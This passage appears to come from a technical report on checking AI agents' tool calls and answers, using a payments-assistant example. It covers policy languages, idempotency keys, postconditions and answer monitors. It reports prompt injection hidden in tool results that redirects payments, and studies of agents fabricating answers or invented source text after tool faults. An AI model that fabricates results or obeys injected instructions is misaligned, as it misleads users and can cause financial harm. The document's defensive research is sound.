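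However, the server writes its own labels, and the protocol doesn't enforce their accuracy. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all of these labels hints and tells clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If `idempotentHint` wrongly marked `send_money` as idempotent, a harness that relied on the label would repeat the call after a timeout and could send the payment twice.

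A missing label is less dangerous if the harness follows the defaults and assumes that an unlabelled tool may change or destroy things and is unsafe to repeat. But many servers omit labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A sensible rule for unknown servers is to let a label add a confirmation step but never remove one.

Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory and extending them to cover what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how much its output can be trusted. They accept that an open market would need a way to establish trust in the labels, and suggest that companies limit agents to trusted vendors or require certification. In their design, a program outside the agent handles enforcement by blocking some calls, allowing others and asking the user about the rest.

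### A rule for `send_money` in AgentSpec

A firm needs some way to write such rules down. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for this purpose. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that activates it, a condition to check, and an enforcement action to take if the condition is true. In plain pseudocode, a rule for the accounts assistant might look like this:

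```
rule confirm_new_payee
  trigger:  the agent is about to call send_money
  check:    the account is not on the approved payee list
  enforce:  ask the employee to confirm
end
```

Suppose the model proposes a payment of €1,240 to Harlow Print's usual account. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs, and the trigger matches because the tool is `send_money`. AgentSpec then looks up the account and finds it on the approved list, so the condition is false and the payment goes ahead.

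Suppose the invoice came with a note that the supplier's bank details had changed, and the model copied the new account number. This account is not on the list, so AgentSpec pauses the run and prompts the employee to approve or refuse the payment. The payment goes out if she approves it, and otherwise the run ends. A rule can also stop the run without asking her, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it propose another action.

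When a rule has several conditions, AgentSpec acts only if all of them are true. Adding "the amount is over €1,000" to the new-payee rule would weaken it, because a fraudster could ask for €990 and avoid the confirmation. A firm that wants to confirm both new payees and large payments needs two rules. It also needs to keep the payee list where neither the agent nor the text it reads can change it. Otherwise an attacker could add an account to the list, much as a planted line defeated the payee rule that Kekatos and colleagues tested.

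### What AgentSpec caught and what it cost

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the language on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software, and wrote 25 rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%.

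The paper puts the figure at over 90%. The difference seems to come from two categories, 58 attempts in total, in which no rule fired. The authors inspected these programs and found that the agent had not written the requested bug, so there was no bug to detect. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 attempts, or 91%. They flagged only 3 of 25 programs that could leak secrets through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes.

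The paper also reviews the 333 flagged programs and judges 58 of them harmless, so about 17% of the alarms were false. All 58 came from four categories in which every flagged program was harmless. In one category, the rule stopped 24 programs for unpacking stored data in a way that can run hidden code, although their data was safe. Every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming work.

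A second experiment, with an agent that controls a robot, did include safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in each of ten categories, and with rules it carried out none. One rule, which stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto things that must stay dry, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% with the rules. If the rules caused the whole drop, they stopped about one in 13 of the safe tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

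The checks added very little delay. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time a person takes to answer a confirmation request, which would account for most of the delay in the accounts assistant.

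In both experiments, the rules targeted risks the authors already knew about, so the results provide little evidence of how the rules would perform on unfamiliar risks.

### Rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and a tenth of the risky cases, then tested its rules on the rest. For the code agent, the rules stopped 87.26% of the risky programs. For the robot, the researchers report that the rules caught 70.96% of the unsafe cases and that 95.56% of alarms were correct. Elsewhere they describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which contradicts the 70.96% figure, so 70.96% is the safer estimate of the detection rate.

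Some of the rules were too narrow. Given examples of important configuration files, the model wrote a rule that protected only the files and folders in those examples. Other rules were too broad. A guideline about pouring liquids safely became a ban on pouring anything, so the robot could not water a plant. For the accounts assistant, the equivalents would be a rule that blocks only the fraudulent account numbers seen so far and one that blocks every payment. A person who reviews the rules before they take effect, as AgentSpec allows, could spot both problems.

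*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write new rules for each request, which allow or forbid particular tools and arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers, whereas AgentSpec lets it through. A forgotten rule can therefore stop a useful call in Progent or allow a harmful one in AgentSpec.

The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it reads any tool results, and may propose changes after later calls. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies the changes automatically if they allow no new calls. Otherwise, someone has to approve them, or the firm can set a policy of accepting or refusing all such changes. In one set of experiments, only 6% of changes needed approval.

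Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. GPT-4o wrote the rules, and the system accepted every proposed change to them, to imitate a careless user.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without Progent | With model-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules blocked all of them.

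Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because an agent can still finish a task after a false alarm. When Progent blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way.

The Harlow Print payment shows a limit of this design. The employee's request does not include an account number, so the first rules might allow `send_money` to any account. After the agent reads the invoice, the model might restrict payments to the account printed there. Progent applies this change automatically because it only removes permissions. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the agent can then pay only the fraudster's account.

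### Valid calls that are wrong for the task

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. Their example is a seller who manipulates an agent into preferring the seller's product over other valid options. The agent has permission to buy any of them, so the purchase doesn't break any rule.

The same problem arises without an attacker. Suppose the employee asks the agent to pay the March invoice, but it picks Harlow Print's April invoice, number 2219, for €1,310. The call still passes the checks because the tool exists, the arguments match the schema, the amount is under the limit, the balance covers it, the payee is on the approved list and the employee may make payments. Rules that take earlier calls into account might catch the error if the agent had never opened the March invoice, but not if it had read both and chosen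 the wrong one.

The firm could ask the employee to confirm every payment. She might notice the wrong invoice number, but Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention. The request would also look normal, because the account, amount and reference are correct for the April invoice.

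## Checks on what the tool returned and what it changed

A payment can pass every check beforehand and still go wrong at the bank or while the result is being returned. Two more checks can run after the call. A result check tests whether the tool could have produced the output. A postcondition check inspects the external system to see whether the intended change happened, and only once.

### Result checks and output schemas

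An MCP tool can publish an output schema, which describes its results in the same way that the argument schema describes its inputs. For `get_transactions`, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "total_rows": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
    "rows": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "date": { "type": "string" },
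          "payee": { "type": "string" },
          "amount": { "type": "number" }
        },
        "required": ["date", "payee", "amount"]
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["total_rows", "rows"]
}
```

The Model Context Protocol lets a server publish an output schema for a tool but doesn't require it. A server that publishes one must return results that conform to it, and the protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that the client validate them. A firm has good reason to run this check itself, because the bug that damages a result may also affect the server's own validation.

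A server that returns structured data should also send the same data as plain text so that older clients can read it. If the harness validates the structured copy but gives the model the text, it will miss any difference between the two.

A schema also can't take account of the dates the agent asked for, because the developer writes it before anyone makes a request. A standard schema can't compare `total_rows` with the number of rows either. A few lines of code in the harness can do both.

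| Result of a request for transactions since 1 March | Schema | Extra code |
|---|---|---|
| The text "service busy" instead of rows | Fails | Not needed |
| An amount given as "1,240 euros" | Fails | Not needed |
| Rows dated February | Passes | Fails |
| 10 rows, with `total_rows` at 18 | Passes | Fails |
| 10 of the 18 rows, with `total_rows` at 10 | Passes | Passes |
| An amount of 1,420 instead of 1,240 | Passes | Passes |
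| A payee name that contains a hostile instruction | Passes | Passes |

When a tool's result fails a check, the harness should give the model an explicit error instead of the faulty data, because the agents in Kraishan's study detected explicit errors far more often than faulty data.

Limits on values miss most errors that look plausible in results, as they do in arguments. The failure in the fifth row of the table is also dangerous, because an agent that receives partial data marked as complete may fabricate a total from it. The discussion of statistical monitors covers how often result checks find anything in live runs.

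### Postconditions

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the outside world after a call has succeeded. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write it as a function *C* of the new state *S*′, which equals 1 only if every expected effect is present and correct. For a tool that records an invoice in a table:

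*C*(*S*′) = (the row exists) ∧ (its invoice number is right) ∧ (its amount is right)

A check that tested only whether the row exists would pass a half-written row. A check on a payment also needs to count payments. "At least one payment to Harlow Print" would pass a double payment, and "the balance fell by €1,200" would fail if another payment left the account at the same moment. A better postcondition is that exactly one payment with the right recipient account, amount and reference has left the payer's account.

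Someone has to write such a statement for each kind of action, because a tool's schema doesn't include the action's intended result. The check must also be able to return "unknown" as well as true or false, for example when a payment is missing from bank records that may be out of date.

### A payment whose reply never arrives

Suppose the firm owes Harlow Print €1,200 for invoice 2231. The harness calls `send_money` and the bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the harness receives only a timeout. If it repeats the call, the bank has no reason to refuse a second payment with the same reference, and the firm pays €2,400 in total.

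Some client software retries like this automatically, before an error reaches the model. When Li added automatic retries to the simulated services, the share of faulty episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

The usual remedy is a request identifier that stays the same across attempts, called an idempotency key. It is separate from the identifier on each MCP message. The server stores the key with the payment. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the original result and does not pay again. Combined with a read-back of the transactions, it works as follows:

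1. The harness creates a key for this payment and logs it with the account, amount and reference.
2. It calls `send_money` with the key. The bank stores the key and pays €1,200, but the reply never arrives.
3. After the timeout, the harness marks the outcome as unknown, not as failed.
4. It calls `get_transactions` and looks for a payment of €1,200 to Harlow Print's account with reference 2231. If it finds one, it logs the payment as complete and does not retry.
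5. If it finds none, it repeats the call with the same key. A bank that already has the key returns the first result. A bank that never received the first request pays now.
6. It reads the transactions again. One match satisfies the postcondition, two raise an alarm, and none means that the payment stays open until a person has looked at it.

### When a retry is safe

Without a key, step 5 is risky, because an empty result in step 4 has three possible explanations. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) replays each decision under all three. The table shows how many payments the firm makes.

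| Next action | The first request never ran | It is still in progress | It ran but is not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a new one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They turn this into a rule. Let *K* be true if the server still honours the original key for the same payment, and let *W* be the set of situations that fit the evidence. A retry is justified if

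*K* ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W* : (the first attempt has ended in *w*) ∧ (it had no effect in *w*)

An ordinary lookup that finds nothing does not meet the second condition, because the first attempt may still be running. A retry after such a lookup turns out well only by luck.

Li proves that no amount of reading can replace the key unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose a harness always completes the payment within *T* minutes when the first request never ran, which means it must send a second request by then. If the first request is actually still in progress, and takes longer than *T* plus any delay in the bank's records, every read before the retry gives the same answer as if that request had never run. The harness therefore retries, and both payments go through.

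Keys also reduce duplicates that occur without an error. Sometimes the network delivers one request twice, but the agent gets a normal reply and has no reason to investigate. In Li's simulation, this fault produced duplicates in 74% of episodes across four models. When every write accepted a key, the figure fell to 7%. Across all faults, offering keys cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

A retry has to use the same key as the original request. Li found no duplicates in 432 retries that reused the original key while the first request was still in progress. Of 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced a duplicate, and so did both retries where the agent invented a new key. Models can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string",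 but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models chose correctly every time, but having the harness attach the key is safer.

Servers delete idempotency keys after a while. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for these keys lets the server choose how long to keep them, but does not specify how a client should confirm that its retries fall within that period. If a bank keeps keys for 24 hours, a retry that waits in a queue over a weekend could pay an invoice a second time.

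### The non-atomic failure study

An action is non-atomic if it can take effect only partly, or without the caller learning of it. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper for such actions, a layer of code around the tools that checks the postcondition before any retry and attaches a key. One model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, carried out two simulated tasks. In the first, it created a customer record, activated it and sent one welcome message. In the second, it entered an invoice in a table and created a matching record.

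The researchers injected four faults: timeouts after the request had gone out, updates that appeared late, partial writes, and conflicts with another user's change. Between the low and high fault levels, the probability rose from 5% to 35% for timeouts, 5% to 25% for late updates, 3% to 15% for partial writes, and 2% to 10% for conflicts. The baseline's prompt told the agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. Both versions could retry each action once. The researchers ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

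| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, baseline | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

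Duplicates fell in all six settings. According to the paper's summary, every reduction was statistically significant, but the p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at the low level and 0.0622 at the medium level, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Task success rose significantly only for the customer task at the high level.

The success figures include some runs in which the agent duplicated an action. At the high level, the wrapped agent succeeded in every customer run but duplicated an action in a fifth of them. The formal postcondition for that task covers the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of welcome messages.

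It is also unclear why the wrapper let any duplicates through, since it used keys. A late update could have triggered an unnecessary retry, but a stable key should have made that retry harmless. However, the wrapper's key formula includes a time window, so if the wrapper recalculated the key for a retry in the next window, the server would have treated the retry as a new request.

A separate experiment on the customer task compared three versions at the medium level. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, a version that checked but never retried in 80%, and the full wrapper in 72%. The duplicate rates were 42%, 20% and 28%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding blind retries.

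The baseline was easy to beat because its prompt forbade the check that a careful agent would make. Li gave a similar check-before-retry wrapper, without keys, to four models that were allowed to check for themselves. The share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once changed by at most one percentage point for three of the models and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest.

### What the checks cost

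Mansoor and colleagues don't report how many calls or how much time or money their wrapper adds, but it adds at least one wait and one read after each unclear failure. Li measured a fuller guard, which attaches keys, reads back, and blocks repeats that it can't verify. The average number of tool calls barely changed (8.6 per episode with the guard, 8.7 without), probably because the models were already making most of the same checks.

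A system that must survive crashes is slower and needs more storage. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built one that records each action before and after it happens, uses keys, reads back after a crash, and seals its evidence against tampering. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, all based on 24 constructed cases. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full system repeated no action, while each of three simpler systems did so in 117. The full system completed 42 operations a second on Linux, against 319 for the simplest system, and stored about 10 kB more per action. The study did not measure how much of the slowdown each part caused.

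Xu also switched off the read-back and kept the keys. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the program crashed just after an action took effect, the system could not determine whether the action had happened. This is partly because the system is designed to report an unfinished action as ambiguous rather than send it again with the same key. Even so, a key only makes repetition harmless, and the harness needs a reply or a successful read-back to determine what happened.

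### Where read-backs fail

Some tools offer no way to read the state they change. For example, a mail tool may send messages without giving access to the sent folder. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, note that databases have recovery protocols for resolving uncertain outcomes, but external tools usually don't. If the harness cannot confirm whether a payment went through, it can repeat the payment and risk paying twice, assume success and risk leaving the invoice unpaid, or request a refund of money that may never have been sent.

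MCP's labels don't help much here. Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools on public servers and point out that none of the four standard labels can specify where to check an outcome. Even `idempotentHint` doesn't supply an idempotency key. A tool can accept one as an ordinary argument, but developers have to check each tool to find out whether it does. An experimental MCP feature called tasks gives the client a handle for checking progress, but the reply containing the handle can also get lost.

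Late updates cause a different problem because they give the harness a misleading answer. In Li's experiments, agents that checked the records after a lost reply produced duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were current. Even current records can mislead. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a query can return the correct count while an older request is still in progress.

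Waiting before the read-back works if the delay is short and known. When every late request took 90 seconds and the guard waited two minutes, the action took effect exactly once in 99% of Li's episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of episodes, which took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When the guard attached keys instead, the figure was 94% and episodes took 1.5 minutes.

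Reading back a write to check it can be worse than having no way to check if the result is misleading. In one simulation, agents duplicated writes in 28 to 31% of episodes with a fault when they could read the writes back, but in only 13% when they could not, because they then usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the true outcome, which a real one may not.

 In that simulation the operator always knew the true outcome, which a real one may not.

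Other people can change the same data. Suppose a colleague pays invoice 2231 through the bank's website just after the harness has read the transactions. The read was correct, but the retry still pays the invoice a second time. The key doesn't prevent this because the colleague's payment has a different key or none. If the colleague pays just before the read, the harness may mistake that payment for its own. *Atomix* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that share a booking, where locks on single calls don't cover the gap between reading, planning and writing. As with the balance check before a payment, only the service can close the gap, here with a conditional write such as "pay this invoice only if it is unpaid". In Xu's tests, plain retries never repeated a status change that had such a condition, because the second request no longer met it.

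A read-back through a faulty server can repeat the server's mistake. Suppose an update makes the payment server treat amounts as cents. When an agent tries to pay Harlow Print €1,200, the server receives 1,200, pays €12, and lists the payment as 1,200. The result has the expected format and the read-back finds exactly one matching payment, but the supplier is still owed €1,188.

### What a second source of data would solve

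A second source might be a statement that the firm downloads directly from the bank, without going through the tool server.

| Problem | Would a second source solve it? |
|---|---|
| The tool offers no way to read state | Yes, if the source records the effect |
| Updates appear late | Only if the source is more current, and never for a request still in progress |
| Other users change the same data | No, because the data can change after either read; this needs a conditional write |
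| The server repeats its own error | Yes, if the source does not get its data from that server |
| A plausible number is wrong | It exposes the difference if it holds the same figure independently, but may not show which figure is right |

Checking more records helps less than checking one that is authoritative. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a shop whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed receive messages about the same events, but the messages can arrive late, twice or never. Simple programs had to decide whether to ship the goods, retry the payment, refund it or wait. A program that read only the processor's record made exactly the right decision in 14.0% of episodes, and one that followed the majority of all four records did so in 33.5%. A program that took no irreversible action until an authoritative query returned a final status did so in 85.4%. That query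 read the simulation's true history, and many real firms have nothing as reliable.

A second source can also raise a false alarm. In Sharma's simulation, a settlement message that arrives twice creates two lines in the bank feed for a single payment, so a postcondition that counts lines would report a double payment. The processor keeps one status per payment, so comparing the bank feed with the processor's record reveals the repeated message.

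## Checking the agent's answer against the tool results

An agent can give a false answer even when every tool worked correctly. Suppose the employee asks the accounts assistant, "How much have we paid Harlow Print this year?" `get_transactions` returns 18 rows. Three of them are payments to Harlow Print, for €980, €1,240 and €1,115, so the right answer is €3,335. Three checks in ordinary code can test the answer before she reads it:

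- A grounding check looks for each value in the answer among the tool results.
- A recomputation check repeats the arithmetic on the rows the agent received.
- A coverage check confirms that the agent made the calls the answer depends on.

| What the agent reports | Grounding | Recomputation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,335, the correct total | Fails, because no row contains the total | Passes | Passes |
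| €3,353, with two digits swapped | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| "The latest payment was €1,240", when it was €1,115 | Passes | Does not apply | Passes |
| €3,335, without calling `get_transactions` | Fails | Has no rows to add | Fails |
| €2,220, because the tool returned only two of the three payments | Fails, because no row contains the total | Passes | Passes |

A grounding check alone would reject the correct total, so a harness should accept a number that passes either grounding or recomputation. This rule would catch the swapped digits and the missing call, but not the wrong payment or the incomplete total.

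### Looking for values in the tool results

A grounding check first needs a rule for which parts of the answer count as values. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) uses text patterns to collect identifiers such as INV-2207, quoted phrases, and numbers of at least two digits. The code then joins all the tool results into one text and searches it for each item. The answer fails if any item is missing. The code also rejects claims such as "updated successfully" if the agent called no tool whose name suggests a change.

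Matching text this literally can easily let wrong amounts through. The pattern extracts 240 from "€1,240", because the comma splits the number and the pattern ignores single digits. It also extracts 240 from "€9,240", and this wrong amount passes because the search finds 240 inside the 1240 that the bank returned. Removing the commas and comparing whole numbers would fix this, but the check still wouldn't show which payment a number belongs to. Gupta acknowledges that a match may concern something else entirely. A firm could have the agent give a payment number with each amount, so that the code can compare the amount with that payment's row.

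Gupta's full set of checks judged all 55 test cases correctly, 30 with faults and 25 without. But Gupta wrote the cases by hand and made each fault visible to one type of check, so the result is not an estimate of the checks' accuracy on real runs. The checks took about 3.4 microseconds per case.

Strict matching can also reject faithful answers that use different wording. In *ToolFailBench*, a set of rules and two language-model judges labelled runs by 19 models. For 17 of the models, the rules alone accepted a smaller share of runs than a majority vote of all three labellers, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

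### Repeating the arithmetic

A recomputation check has to specify which operation the question calls for and which rows it covers. "Total paid" means a sum, but the code also has to specify whether to subtract refunds. If the agent and the check both fail to subtract them, they will produce the same wrong number and the check will pass.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes a database agent with checks for some of these errors. The checks test whether a query covered the right period, applied the filters that the firm's definition of the figure requires, and returned possible values. They rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a later validation. All the checks, whether they run before or after the query, rely on the same definitions of the firm's figures, so an error in a definition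 can escape them all.

### Checking that the calls took place

An agent can give a correct answer without using its tools. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found this at the chip maker Infineon while testing agents that extract figures from component datasheets. One model gave correct values without opening a datasheet and invented source text to support them. The cause was a harness setting that forced the output into a fixed format and also blocked the text that begins a tool call. Comparing the values with the datasheet could not reveal the problem, because the values were correct.

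Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that check only which tools an agent called. One flags a run that never called a tool that reads the datasheet. The other flags a run that opened the datasheet but never searched its text or extracted a table. The rules raised no alarms on 207 normal runs with correct values, but those runs repeat the same 25 questions, so the rules could still raise false alarms on up to about 11% of questions. The rules also caught all 50 planted failures, but Ye and Lin had created these by withholding exactly the tools the rules check for.

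The rules can't detect an agent that reads the wrong document. In another 100 runs, the tools returned either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. Agents answered in 8 of these runs, always incorrectly, and six answers repeated information from the wrong datasheet. A coverage check for the accounts assistant should therefore require a successful `get_transactions` call with dates that cover the whole year, rather than only look for the tool's name.

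Even a simple coverage check can catch many failures. The models in *ToolFailBench* skipped the tool in 12 to 29% of the tasks that needed one, and this was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. The models added invented information to a tool's result in at most 2.4% of tasks.

### How often agents fabricate after a fault

Kaynar and colleagues tested how agents respond when a tool fails. They gave four agents 30 tasks in a sandbox with real files, databases, a shell and a local web server. Every task had a second route to the answer in case the first failed. They ran each agent three times on each task with each applicable type of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs with faults. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each answer with the known truth and graded it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, meaning that the agent gave no result or said it couldn't get the data.

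| Agent | Model released | Correct | Fabricated | Correct with the monitor described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 18.9% | 25.9% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 33.0% | 18.7% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 74% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did.

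| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data (missing rows or altered numbers, with no error) | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program ended with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
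| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The figure for partial data probably understates the danger, because the 307 runs with this fault include 84 in which it changed nothing, for example when the tool had returned only one row.

Agents seem to invent answers more often when they retry a broken tool less. When a lasting fault produced a visible error, agents that repeated the failed call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that repeated it three times or more. With partial or malformed data, agents rarely repeated the call at all, because nothing appeared to be wrong. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion".

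An experiment tested the explanation by changing only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an outright refusal. Telling the agents never to invent data reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but left it at about 40% with partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected the missing rows can't apply the instruction to them.

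### The four-stage answer check

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error has appeared in a run, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice. The final answer also has to pass four stages:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
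3. **Recomputation.** For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. It does this before the grounding stage can reject anything, so that a correct total doesn't count as an invention.
4. **Drift.** The second model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

An answer needs only one genuine value to pass the grounding stage. After a rejection, the agent is told to correct the answer and may resubmit it once. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

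| Outcome over all faulted runs | No monitor | Without the drift stage | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The monitor increased correct answers and reduced fabrication overall, though Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The paper calls the version without the drift stage "code-only", but that version probably still included the second model's advice during the run, so the improvement may not be due to code alone. The recomputation stage also rejected some correct answers because it misread tasks that asked for a derived figure, such as a converted total. The results cover only runs with a fault, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for healthy runs.

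### Why a grounded answer can be false

The monitor helped least with partial data. In the sales-table example, the agent retrieves only half of the table and reports a total of $32,000, when the true total is $48,750. No row contains the reported total, so the recomputation stage adds up the retrieved rows, also gets $32,000, and passes the answer. The drift stage doesn't flag it either, because the agent answered the right question.

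Recomputation can't find the missing $16,750 because it uses the same incomplete rows as the agent. The monitor would need information from outside those rows, such as a row count from a separate query. The monitor also became active only after an error, and truncated data doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs in the partial-data condition.

A tool can cause the same problem without malfunctioning. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive that held 4,772 documents dated 1920. The assistant's search tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". An answer that the archive holds exactly 20 documents from 1920 would be false, even though the number 20 appears in the tool result.

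When tool output omitted such limits on the number of results, three models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) made unsupported claims in 62% of their answers. When the output included the true total and instructions for how to treat it, the models made no unsupported claims. Jeffries also asked three verifier models to judge 30 false answers based on limited searches, capped results or estimates. The verifiers accepted all 30 when the tool output omitted the relevant fact and rejected all 30 when the output included it.

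Sometimes the harness removes data from a tool result before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 720 runs in which a harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. One field in the shortened results reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls. This case is easier to check because the harness had the full result. If it keeps a copy, the recomputation can use the full result.

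Incomplete results also seem common in practice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and recorded problems with completeness 28 times, more than any other kind of problem. The paper describes its findings as illustrative, not representative.

Missing data is less dangerous when the agent can see that it is missing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, that its tool always failed to provide. When the result was cut off before the value, only 3.5% of responses were dishonest, meaning they gave an unsupported value or a false reason for not having one. The model had no value to report in these cases, whereas it can still calculate a total from half a sales table. Redacted results led to the highest rate of dishonest responses, 45.3%, and explicit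 errors led to none.

The model sometimes reported unusable tool output, such as "#Zx!!", as the balance. A grounding check would accept this, because the text appears in the tool result. When Sethi and colleagues made the model write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Ordinary code can read this line. But every tool in the test had failed, so the test couldn't measure how often a model would write FAILED after a good result.

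### A validator that knows the right calls

An answer can also match a tool result that is about the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) built a four-component validator to measure such errors.

| Component | What it tests | For the question about Harlow Print |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent made every required call, in the required order | It called `get_transactions` |
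| Parameters | The calls that ran had the right arguments | The dates cover this year |
| State | The task made exactly the intended changes | Not needed, because the task changes nothing |
| Answer | Every required value is present, and every value comes from the right results, the request, or simple calculations on the results | The total comes from this year's rows |

The validator accepts a run only if the run passes every component that applies. It covers all three kinds of check, but it works only if the correct calls are known in advance. Gurram could determine them because the tasks came from templates and most of the simulated tools always gave the same result for the same arguments. This usually isn't possible in live monitoring, so the validator is mainly useful for testing agents.

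The validator's verdicts differed from those of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The annotators had seen a description of each task but not the correct result. Gurram compared the 18 runs with replayed tool results and found that the validator was right in 16 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. Simple text matching did far worse than the validator. On the same 306 runs, it gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a score of 63.4%, while the validator gave it 5.6%.

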